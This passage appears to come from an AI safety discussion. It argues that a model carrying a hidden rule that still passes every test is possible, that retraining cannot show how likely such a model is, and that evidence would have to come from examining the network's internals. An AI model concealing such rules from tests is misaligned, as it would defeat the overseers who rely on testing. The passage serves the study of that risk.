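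The example shows that such a model is possible, but it does not show that training would produce one. Retraining could not show how likely such a model is, because every run would pass the same tests whether or not it contained the hidden rule. Evidence would have to come from examining the network's internals, or from a better understanding of which solutions training favours.
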